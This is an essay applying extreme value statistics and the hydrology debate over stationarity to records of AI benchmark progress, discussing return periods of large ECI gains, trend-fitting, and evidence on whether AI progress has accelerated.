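What is the return period of a gain above 10 points? That is more than eight months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, all in one release, and larger than any gain in the series. The simplest approach is to treat all twelve gains as exceedances of a threshold of zero. If the shape is also zero, σ equals the mean:

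Chance that a record gain exceeds 10 = e^(−10/2.15) = 0.96%

Return period = 1/(6.9 × 0.0096) = 15 years

We can see how much the shape matters by changing ξ while keeping the mean at 2.15. This requires setting the scale to 2.15 × (1 − ξ).

| Shape | Chance that a record gain exceeds 10 points | Return period | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | Never (ceiling at 9.3 points) | 0 |
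| 0 | 0.96% | 15 years | 28% |
| +0.3 | 2.6% | 5.6 years | 59% |

Twelve gains are too few to tell which row is right. In large samples, the standard error of the shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.29 for n = 12 and a shape of zero. The shapes in all three rows are therefore within about one standard error of zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about a hundred gains, or more than fourteen years at the current rate, and the rate and the distribution of sizes would have to stay the same throughout.

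Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting the curve, picks the values that make the observed gains most probable. Here it gives a shape of about −0.4 and a ceiling of 7.4 points, but the data don't rule out a 10-point gain. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two shapes fit the data, gives a p-value of about 0.20 against a shape of zero and 0.06 against +0.3, so it rejects neither at the usual 5% level. These p-values are rough because there are so few observations.

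Newer records change the answer noticeably. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. If we use Lee's scores for those two models and the five-point gain reported for Fable 5.2, the new gains are about 1.5, 2 and 5 points. The mean of all fifteen gains is then 2.29, and a 10-point gain has a return period of 11 years with a shape parameter of zero.

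But this leaves out the three points that Astra's score gained between the two sources, a period in which Epoch AI changed its scoring method. Dividing the whole rise, from o1-mini's original 136.6 to 174, by fifteen gives a mean of 2.49 and lowers the return period to 8 years. At a shape of −0.3, the ceiling rises to 10.8 points, so a gain that was above the ceiling in June now has a return period of roughly 900 years.

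These figures illustrate the method and shouldn't be used as forecasts. The shape is one of several things the data don't determine.

### What else the example gets wrong

A threshold of zero is low enough to include every record gain, even the 0.29 points that separate GPT-5 Pro from GPT-5. If the generalized Pareto curve described all of them well, raising the threshold should make little difference. Here is the same calculation with the original twelve gains and a shape of zero.

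| Threshold, in points | Gains above it | Mean excess | Return period of a gain above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.15 | 15 years |
| 1 | 9 | 1.70 | 38 years |
| 2 | 7 | 1.03 | 580 years |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.49 | 90 years |

No range of thresholds gives stable results. The estimate varies almost fortyfold, and the mean excess falls and then rises, when it should follow a straight line. Only three gains remain in the last row, so the rise may be a chance result of o1's large gain.

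The return period also depends on where the series starts, and an analyst could defend any of the three starting points considered here. Starting one model earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds o1-mini's gain of 6.64 points and shortens the return period at threshold zero from 15 years to 8. Starting one model later, with o1, removes the gain of 6.03 points and lengthens the return period to 35 years.

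Record gains are also not independent draws. A model enters the series only if it beats the current record, so a large gain raises the score that later models must beat. Companies also decide how to divide their progress into releases. OpenAI released o3-pro two months after o3 and GPT-5 Pro two months after GPT-5, adding less than half a point each time. If we count each of these pairs as one release, the same total progress comes in ten gains instead of twelve, and the return period falls from 15 years to about 8.

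The gains also may not come from one distribution, because the series combines models from several companies. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the index sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, the record series switches between companies at different stages, and its average gain comes from a mixture of distributions.

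The gains also contain measurement error. The 90% intervals for the record-setting models in the original series, excluding GPT-5, whose score is fixed, are 4.7 points wide on average, more than twice the average gain. If the errors were independent between models, the error in a typical gain would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly the size of the gain. The models share many benchmarks, so some of the error probably cancels. But selecting records adds error, because a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to enter the series, and the next gain then looks too small.

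Benchmarks lose precision as scores approach 100%, so measurement can be worst in the tail. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of a difficult mathematics test, in which a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Much of an apparent 10-point gain by a very strong model could therefore be noise, which can make a tail look heavier than it is.

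The scoring rules add their own uncertainty. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change of method moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but that is nearly half an average gain. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to one of the choices involved. The new method can't handle perfect scores, so it replaces anything above 99.9% with 99.9%, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The exact cut-off matters because the index uses a logistic curve, on which ability keeps rising as the score approaches 100%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, 99.9% corresponds to an ability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a cut-off of 99.99%, it would be 44 points. Other benchmarks dilute the effect on a model's overall score, but the choice of cut-off still adds a source of uncertainty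 that river measurements don't have.

### Checking a fit

With better data and a chosen threshold, an analyst would next check the fitted curve against the observations, usually starting with a quantile plot. The analyst sorts the observations and plots each one against the value the curve predicts for that rank. If the fit is good, the points lie close to a diagonal line.

If the twelve gains were exponential draws with a mean of 2.15 points, the largest would average 6.7 points, the second largest 4.5 and the third largest 3.5. The actual values are 6.0, 3.2 and 2.8. The fifth smallest would average 1.1 but is 1.96. The gains are more concentrated between 2 and 3 points than exponential draws would be, which is why maximum likelihood gives a negative shape. The mismatch isn't decisive, because the second largest of twelve such draws has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so 3.2 is within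 one standard deviation of its average.

Quantile plots can mislead, especially at the top. A plot often places the largest of n observations against the value that a single draw has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding. For twelve exponential draws, that value is 2.56 times the mean (ln 13 ≈ 2.56), but the largest draw averages 3.10 times the mean because it is occasionally very large. The top point therefore tends to sit above the line even when the curve is exactly right.

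De Vilmarest and Wintenberger missed first place on one of the three rainfall events because of this bias. Their test indicated a lower threshold, but they disliked its quantile plot and picked a higher one by eye. They estimated 0.12 events per run, when the true figure was 0.24. The thresholds indicated by their test would have given 0.22 or 0.26.

The test they had overruled treats extrapolation as a betting game. Take the few largest observations and go through them from the smallest to the largest. At each step, compare the real value with a value simulated from the fitted curve for the same rank. Before each comparison, a gambler bets on whether the simulated value will be too high or too low, and the gambler's stake is multiplied by

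1 + (γ − 0.5) × (simulated value − real value)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the gambler's choice for that round. A γ above 0.5 is a bet that the simulation will be too high. If the model predicts each next value correctly on average, no strategy can make the stake grow on average, whatever the gambler has learned from earlier rounds. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. If the model keeps erring in the same direction, a gambler who notices the pattern gets richer. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville turns this into a test: under a correct model, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so an analyst who sees it happen can reject the model.

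The game is useful because it tests the step an extrapolation takes, from large values to still larger ones, but there are few large values to bet on. de Vilmarest and Wintenberger played only three rounds to choose their thresholds, and found that the preferred threshold could change a lot if they played five. They acknowledge that three rounds give no robust guarantee. By their formula, if the model is always wrong by half a unit in the same direction, the best constant bet multiplies the stake by 1.25 per round. Multiplying the stake by twenty then takes fourteen rounds. The original AI series has only twelve gains, so even betting on all of them would fall short.

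The most convincing check uses data that played no part in the fit, which here means the three newer gains of about 1.5, 2 and 5 points. Under the exponential curve fitted to the first twelve gains, the chance that at least one of three gains reaches 5 points is 27%. Under the maximum-likelihood curve, which has a ceiling of 7.4 points, it is 18%. Both curves pass, so the check gives little help in choosing between them, even though a 10-point gain is possible under the exponential curve and impossible under the other.

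More years of data improve the estimate only slowly, as with floods. Three years without a 10-point gain would raise the odds of a 15-year return period over a 5.6-year one by a factor of only 1.4.

### Judging one exceptional record

A fitted tail can also be used to judge whether a startling result belongs with the earlier ones. A famous case comes from athletics, where the women's 3,000-metre record had stood at 8 minutes 22.62 seconds since 1984. In September 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Runners’ Historic Week Has Downside* reported, the Chinese runner Wang Junxia ran 8:12.19 in a heat and took another six seconds off the record in the next day's final. The two runs lowered the record by about 16 seconds.

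Robinson and Tawn (1995), in *Statistics for Exceptional Athletics Records*, developed extreme value methods for such records as people increasingly suspected that drugs lay behind them. They estimated the best possible performance for the current population of athletes. For running times, the extremes are the lowest values, so a negative shape parameter implies a fastest possible time instead of a highest possible value. Analyses of the 1993 runs also kept several of the best performances from each year, which made better use of a short data series than keeping only the best one (pure block maxima).

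A run faster than the estimated limit would be strong evidence that something had changed. A run slower than the limit is harder to interpret, because the limit is itself uncertain, often by more than the size of the record in question, and because a result within the limit can still be very unlikely. For example, under the maximum-likelihood curve for the AI gains, a gain of 7 points is below the ceiling of 7.4, but the chance that a record gain is that large is only about 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who considered that chance would want an explanation, even though the gain is possible.

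Statistics can't explain Wang's runs. According to *A Look at the Women's World Records* (2016), from the running site LetsRun.com, Chinese state media reported that year that Wang and nine teammates had admitted to state-sponsored doping in a letter signed in 1995. If the letter is accurate, the runs came from a different process than the earlier record, and an analyst estimating what undoped athletes can do should leave them out. In a later model, which also lets the distribution of each year's fastest times change, Tawn and colleagues discounted the records of athletes found to have doped, including the sprinter Ben Johnson's, according to Lancaster University (2016).

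A similar question applies to Claude Fable 5.2 on a smaller scale. Under the exponential curve, about one record gain in ten is at least as large as its 5 points, so at 6.9 record gains a year, one should occur about every year and a half. The model looks more unusual when compared with the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before the scoring method changed, was at about 168 on the model's release date. The model scored almost exactly at the upper end of the 90% band for the next record, which was about 174. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but caution that this is one data point. If AI is speeding up research, the twelve earlier gains come from a slower process, and a tail fitted to them would underestimate future gains.

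## How to tell whether the process has changed: the dispute in hydrology

Fifteen record gains are too few to show whether Claude Fable 5.2 came from the same process as its predecessors or from a faster one. Hydrologists face the same problem with far longer data series, and they still disagree about how to solve it. Since 2008, much of their debate has been about one short article that declared stationarity dead.

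### The case against stationarity as the default

In the article, Milly and colleagues argued that, because of human-caused climate change, stationarity "should no longer serve as a central, default assumption" in water planning. Dams and levees last for decades, and engineers size them on that assumption. Milly and colleagues put the world's spending on water infrastructure at over half a trillion dollars a year. They had no replacement ready for the assumption, but called finding one crucial.

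Their argument rests mainly on physics. Warmer air can hold more water, which affects how hard it rains, and warming changes how much water is stored as snow. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) explain in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* why they consider this a new kind of problem. Hydrologists have long allowed for dams, drainage and growing cities, but those changes affect one river basin at a time, and engineers can check their methods on other basins. Climate change affects rivers everywhere, including those nobody has built on, and engineers have no other planet on which to test a forecast.

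### Change in a river and change in a model

In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari object that the 2008 article confuses nonstationarity with change. Rivers change all the time, whereas stationarity is a property of mathematical models of rivers. In a nonstationary model, some statistical property, such as the mean, follows a deterministic function of time, which the modeller can write down in advance. They therefore propose asking whether anyone can predict the change in deterministic terms. If not, the change is part of the randomness.

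Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, show how a stationary model can include unpredictable change. Suppose a river's yearly flow varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 3 units, and the mean shifts at random each year with a standard deviation of 4. Because nobody can forecast the shifts, the flow in every future year has the same probability distribution, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The model is therefore stationary, although the flow varies more than it would around a fixed mean.

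Koutsoyiannis and Montanari set two conditions for using a nonstationary model. The modeller must work out, by reasoning that does not depend on the record, how the process changes over time, and the resulting function must then fit data not used to build the model. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo give the seasons as an example in *Untenable nonstationarity*. We know from astronomy that summer and winter will keep alternating, so the record is needed only to estimate how far the river rises and falls.

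A line drawn through a rising record meets neither condition. It also explains part of the variation as a trend, which leaves less of it to chance, so an engineer will underestimate the uncertainty if that explanation is wrong.

### How long memory imitates a trend

The critics' main explanation for a steady rise in the record of an unchanged process is long memory, also called long-term persistence. In a process with long memory, wet years tend to follow wet years, and the correlation between years fades so slowly that the process can stay above or below its mean for decades. The Hurst coefficient, H, measures the strength of this memory. It is 0.5 for a process without memory and approaches 1 as the memory gets stronger.

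In the standard model of long memory with H = 0.9, the correlation is 0.74 between neighbouring years, 0.45 between years a decade apart, and 0.29 between years a century apart. In a simple short-memory process with the same correlation between neighbouring years, it would fall to 0.05 after a decade and almost zero after a century.

Koutsoyiannis (2008), in *On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools*, generated an artificial series from a stationary process with H = 0.9, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The first 64 values climb, and their correlation with time is 0.65. If the values were independent, the chance of a correlation that strong would be less than one in 100 million. In the extended series of 1,024 values, the climb is one of many swings around the same mean.

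Long memory has this effect because each new year adds little new information. The average of n independent values has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single value. With long memory, it is σ/n^(1−H). For 64 years and H = 0.9, that is 0.66σ, compared with 0.125σ if the years were independent. An average over n years with long memory is as precise as an average over n^(2−2H) independent years, so at H = 0.9, 64 years are equivalent to 2.3 independent years, and 1,024 years to four.

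We can also work out how often long memory would fool an analyst who compares the first half of a record with the second. Take 64 years of a series with a standard deviation of 1. If the years were independent, the difference between the two 32-year averages would have a standard deviation of √(2/32) = 0.25. With H = 0.9, it is

√[2 × 32^(2H−2) × (2 − 2^(2H−1))] = 0.51

Values within the same 32 years also stay close together, so the standard deviation within each half is typically only 0.72. An analyst who assumes independence would therefore expect differences of about 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18 and would call any difference above twice that, 0.36, significant at the 5% level, but differences that large occur about 48% of the time. The same approximate calculation gives the following results for other values of H.

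| Hurst coefficient | Number of independent years that would fix the mean as well as these 64 | Chance of a false alarm from a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 28 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 48% |

Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, found much the same by simulation. They generated series with no trend and applied the usual test, which fits a straight line and checks whether the slope differs from zero. With H at about 0.85, the test gave a significant result about half the time, and lengthening the records to 2,000 values did not help. A test that Cohn and Lins adjusted for long memory had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5%, and was only slightly worse than the usual test at detecting real trends in series without memory.

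It is less certain how much long memory real rivers have. Cohn and Lins cite a 663-year record of the Nile with an H of 0.89. For US rivers, they cite estimates mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, but these are based on the assumption that all the correlation between years comes from long memory. The records are so short that short memory could explain the correlation equally well.

### "Premature"

Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, accepts that rivers may have trends but thinks it was premature to declare stationarity dead. Even a series with a trend has a random part, which is often stationary. Matalas also doubts that a trend in either direction can continue far into the future without catastrophe. A river may instead settle around a new average, and a stationary model would then apply again. In the meantime, Matalas argues, water systems have enough spare capacity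 to cope with conditions their designers did not expect. He makes this claim only for relatively short periods, so it is less reassuring for a dam that has to last eighty years.

Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, emphasise how little anyone knows about the long-term behaviour of rivers and climate. They write that in such circumstances "humility may be more important than physics", and that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be preferable to a sophisticated one that may not match reality. Their argument is about which mistakes are easier to tolerate, and it would still apply if climate change were altering every river.

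### What the tests find in real rivers

*On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States* (Villarini, Serinaldi and colleagues, 2009) examined 50 gauges with at least 100 years of data each. It used the Pettitt test to look for abrupt changes and three other tests to look for gradual trends. It also fitted distributions whose parameters could change over time, and estimated the Hurst coefficient to see whether long memory could explain the results. It concluded that the end of stationarity is easier to proclaim than to prove from annual flood peaks.

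All 50 basins underwent significant changes in land use during the century, and reservoirs regulated many of them. If a hundred years of flood peaks cannot settle whether the process has changed in basins that people have altered so much, the peaks are weak evidence either way.

In *On the Stationarity of Flood Peaks for the Eastern United States*, Villarini and Smith (2010) studied 572 river gauges with at least 75 years of data. Where the distribution of floods had changed, the change was usually abrupt and often coincided with the start of river regulation. They found little evidence, as of 2009, that climate change had increased floods in the region.

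Serinaldi and colleagues argue that trend tests can't establish nonstationarity, and support this with two artificial river records. One consists of independent random values with a step added in the middle, so its distribution does change. The other is a 100-year stretch of a stationary process with long memory (H = 0.8). Tests found a significant shift in both around 1974–75, including tests designed to allow for memory. These corrections failed partly because memory looks weaker in a short record than it is, and the estimated H for the stationary river was only 0.66.

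Serinaldi and colleagues then tested 250 US rivers, using data from 1951 to 2011 and excluding rivers whose flow people had noticeably altered. At the 5% level, 12 or 13 of the 250 should show a "significant" trend by chance, and anything from about 6 to 20 would be unremarkable. Standard tests often found more than that. They then simulated stationary daily flows with the same memory as the real ones, and used the simulations to set how large a trend had to be to count as significant. Under this stricter standard, the number of significant trends fell to about what chance would produce.

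They stress that a stationary model with realistic memory can produce the observed trends, and so can a model in which the odds change, so the result does not show that the rivers are stationary. They would use trend tests only to decide which records deserve a closer look. Testing whether a river changed is pointless if an engineer already knows about a dam and needs to estimate how much the river changed. The test also can't reveal a dam the engineer doesn't know about, because a significant result only means that the record doesn't look like independent draws from one distribution.

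### The cost of extra parameters

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argue against adding a trend to the model just in case, because each extra parameter makes the estimates less precise. A correct trend removes a bias, but the engineer has to weigh this against the larger random error.

The hypothetical river in the previous section, with a 100-year flood of 29.2 feet, has yearly peaks with a standard deviation of about 2.6 feet. With 60 independent years of data, an engineer who assumes no trend can estimate the average peak with a standard error of 0.3 feet. If the engineer fits a straight-line trend and extends it 30 years beyond the record, the standard error is 1.2 feet. Fitting the trend reduces the typical error only if the true trend is more than about 1.9 feet a century. This comparison favors fitting the trend, because it assumes that any real change follows a straight line and continues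 for another 30 years.

In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reworked three published examples of nonstationary flood analysis, adding the uncertainty from choosing the form of the model. They found that when the form is chosen only by fitting the data, a nonstationary model may make the estimates no more accurate or credible, and can give physically inconsistent results. In such cases they recommend a stationary model, with the uncertainty widened to allow for long memory.

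Nonstationary models can produce large changes in estimated return periods. *Flood frequency analysis for nonstationary annual peak records* (Villarini, Smith and colleagues, 2009) fitted a model with changing parameters to floods in an urban basin. The estimated return period of one size of flood fell from over 5,000 years in 1957 to about 8 years in 2007. The direction of the change is believable, because urban growth is a well-understood cause of larger floods. But the 5,000-year figure depends heavily on the chosen curve, because no record of ordinary length could show how often such a flood occurred under the conditions of 1957.

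### The reply from Milly and colleagues

In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that any model needs a stationary random part, that extra parameters increase the variance of the estimates, and that long memory can make a stationary process look nonstationary. They say they never proposed identifying the effects of climate change from river records alone, or relying entirely on climate models. They also say that nobody has yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

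But they think their critics worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed trends. Suppose the same hypothetical river's peaks rise by 3 feet a century. Over a 60-year record, the original 100-year flood becomes a 41-year flood, but the usual trend test would miss the rise about two times in three. If the river has long memory, a test properly adjusted for it would miss the rise even more often.

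A test can also miss a change that we know is real. Cohn and Lins applied several trend tests to northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. The estimated warming was about half a degree Celsius per century in every test, but the p-value ranged from about 10^−27, when the test treated years as independent, to 7%, when it allowed for both short and long memory. By the usual 5% standard, the trend was not significant in the more cautious tests. Greenhouse gases were nevertheless warming the planet, and part of the evidence comes from physics that does not depend on the temperature record.

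Milly and colleagues therefore want to combine river data with climate theory, models and expert judgement. They regard climate projections as samples of possible futures, each subject to error. A planner could estimate the probabilities of these futures, or use extreme ones to find failures worth preventing regardless of their probability. They answer the objection that the projections are unreliable by arguing that no model is perfectly reliable, not even models of the effects of urban growth. In their view, a model's imperfection is no reason to ignore the process it describes.

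### A working rule

Despite the titles of their papers, the two sides agree that a trend in a record is not enough to justify modelling a change over time. This agreement and the critics' conditions lead to a rule. Modellers should include a change over time when they know the mechanism behind it and can predict its future course, but not merely because a test found a trend. The future course matters because a design has to work in years that the record does not cover. Koutsoyiannis (2011) had already required such a prediction in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*.

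| What the analyst knows | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism and its future course | A planned reservoir with known operating rules | Let the distribution change over time |
| A past change that will last | A dam completed decades ago | Adjust the older data to present conditions, then use a stationary model |
| The mechanism, but not its future course | Climate change in a single river basin | Disputed |
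| Only that the record has a trend | An unexplained rise over 60 years | Use a stationary model with wide uncertainty, and look for a cause |

The sides disagree most about the third row. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would use a stationary model and allow for more uncertainty. Milly and colleagues reply that if the future is more uncertain than the past, the distribution has changed, so the model is nonstationary by definition. Serinaldi and colleagues answer that long memory makes a process more variable at all times, and that short records underestimate this variability. The future would then be more variable than the record suggests, but no more variable than the past actually was.

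The choice can affect the size of a levee, even though the dispute is partly about words. Suppose an engineer expects the typical peak on the hypothetical river to shift by 2 feet but has no idea in which direction. Averaging the two possibilities raises the yearly chance of a 29.2-foot flood from 1% to 1.5%. If the engineer knows the shift will be upward, the chance is 2.7%. Widening the uncertainty around the old average can therefore understate the risk when the mechanism shifts peaks in a known direction.

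The sides also differ over how much an analyst must know about the future course of a change. Serinaldi and colleagues require the analyst to be certain of the change's existence and general course, though not its exact size, and to rule out other explanations. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also require a successful test on new data. For a slow change such as the effect of climate on floods, that test could take decades, and Milly and colleagues point out that water managers have to act before they can observe the effect well.

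## What AI trajectories show about change

A century of flood records is often not enough to show whether a river has changed. The record of AI progress covers only a few years, but the changes in it are large enough to detect. To account for them in a return period, an analyst also needs to know what caused them and whether those causes will last.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures of AI ability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is ability, t is time, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

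| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A step, a new pace, or both |
| Broken line | A line that may bend once | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
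| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at date t₀ |

A curve with more parameters usually fits its own data more closely, so Epoch AI scored the curves on models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later ones. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test until no models were left, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score, chosen in advance, was the typical error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit. Epoch AI also dropped observations one at a time to check whether the ranking depended on any of them.

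On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off step up and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, and curves that fit past data equally well can give vastly different forecasts.

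The split also benefits from hindsight. Nobody listing curves in June 2024 would have known to treat reasoning models separately, because OpenAI released the first ones that September. The fits use few points, in some cases only four or five at the start.

On WeirdML V2, a single line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their training at such a restricted setting. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on tests that people chose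 with current models in mind. A flaw in that selection could produce the same bend in both.

### How much faster?

Epoch AI's ECI slopes are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, but the ratio between them depends heavily on GPT-4. Nine of the ten models behind the slower line came out in the twelve months from February 2024, and GPT-4 came out almost a year before the first of them. A line through those nine alone rises 10.8 points a year, which reduces the acceleration from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold.

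The date of the change is uncertain for the same reason. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI linked both to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the April date is right, reasoning models cannot fully explain the acceleration in the ECI.

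METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. After revising its tasks in early 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. The revision could account for some of the difference, since by Costa's comparison of the two versions, the new tasks alone would shorten the doubling time from seven months to about six. Doublings between 2 and 30 minutes also took less real improvement than doublings beyond 30 minutes. Fithian gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes, so later models had to cross most of that easier range.

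Errors in the human times are less of a worry. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by at most 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

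### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In early 2026, some forecasters expected growth in the time horizon to return to its earlier, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. They thought reinforcement learning had grown quickly because it started as a small part of training. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 2% of a developer's computing power, and that amount grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share is multiplied by 2.5 each year and reaches half after about three and a half years. From then on, it cannot grow much faster than the total, so one source of rapid gains disappears.

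The ECI does not show this slowdown yet. The record score rose by 7.4 points in the 180 days between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. It had risen by 12.6 points over the previous year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above the extended trend line. The time horizon is less useful for checking this, because METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026 and later measurements use new tasks. The forecast also covered 2027, so it could still come true.

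### A break in pretraining loss

In 2026, a much sharper change appeared in how well OpenAI's models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models in that record, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the bend and 14% a year after it. The steeper part covers less than a year.

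Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports no matching break from trend in two measures of ability, the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI. METR hypothesizes that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. The note containing this hypothesis had less review than METR's usual reports.

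Loss and ability have diverged before, in the opposite direction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage of training, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it can't reflect such a gain. An analyst would have needed the ECI to detect the break of 2024 and loss to detect the break of 2026.

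The 2026 break may also have an ordinary cause. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. On this account, some of the later gains belong to the earlier years. If we average two years at the old pace with nine months at the new one, the loss falls by about 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the old pace instead of seven. The steep part would also end once OpenAI had used up the backlog. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

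### Discoveries in the outside world

Benchmarks measure what AI can do only indirectly, so it also helps to check whether people are discovering things faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes around January 2026 in public records of software flaws, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

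The change is clearest for software flaws. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library for encryption. The table shows how many flaws each project disclosed.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate, relative to 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
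| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The change in these rates is clear without a test, but the rates depend on effort as well as ability. METR suggests that people may simply have spent far more money looking for flaws. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, so the gap may narrow.

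In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but that count is a poor measure of the papers' value. Lists of open problems are a stricter test, but few of the problems get solved. Mathematicians solved 13 problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, two more and half of a third had been solved. Even if we count the half as a whole, the chance of three or more solutions in that time at the old rate is about 11%.

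METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. AI made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. The lack of clear acceleration is surprising if AI is speeding up its own development, because better algorithms are one of the main ways it would do so. But METR notes that companies may be keeping better algorithms secret.

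### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Much of the argument concerns Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The seven-month lead is somewhat smaller than o1-mini's lead on the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautions that Mythos is a single data point and that its lead might come from an increase in training compute too large to sustain.

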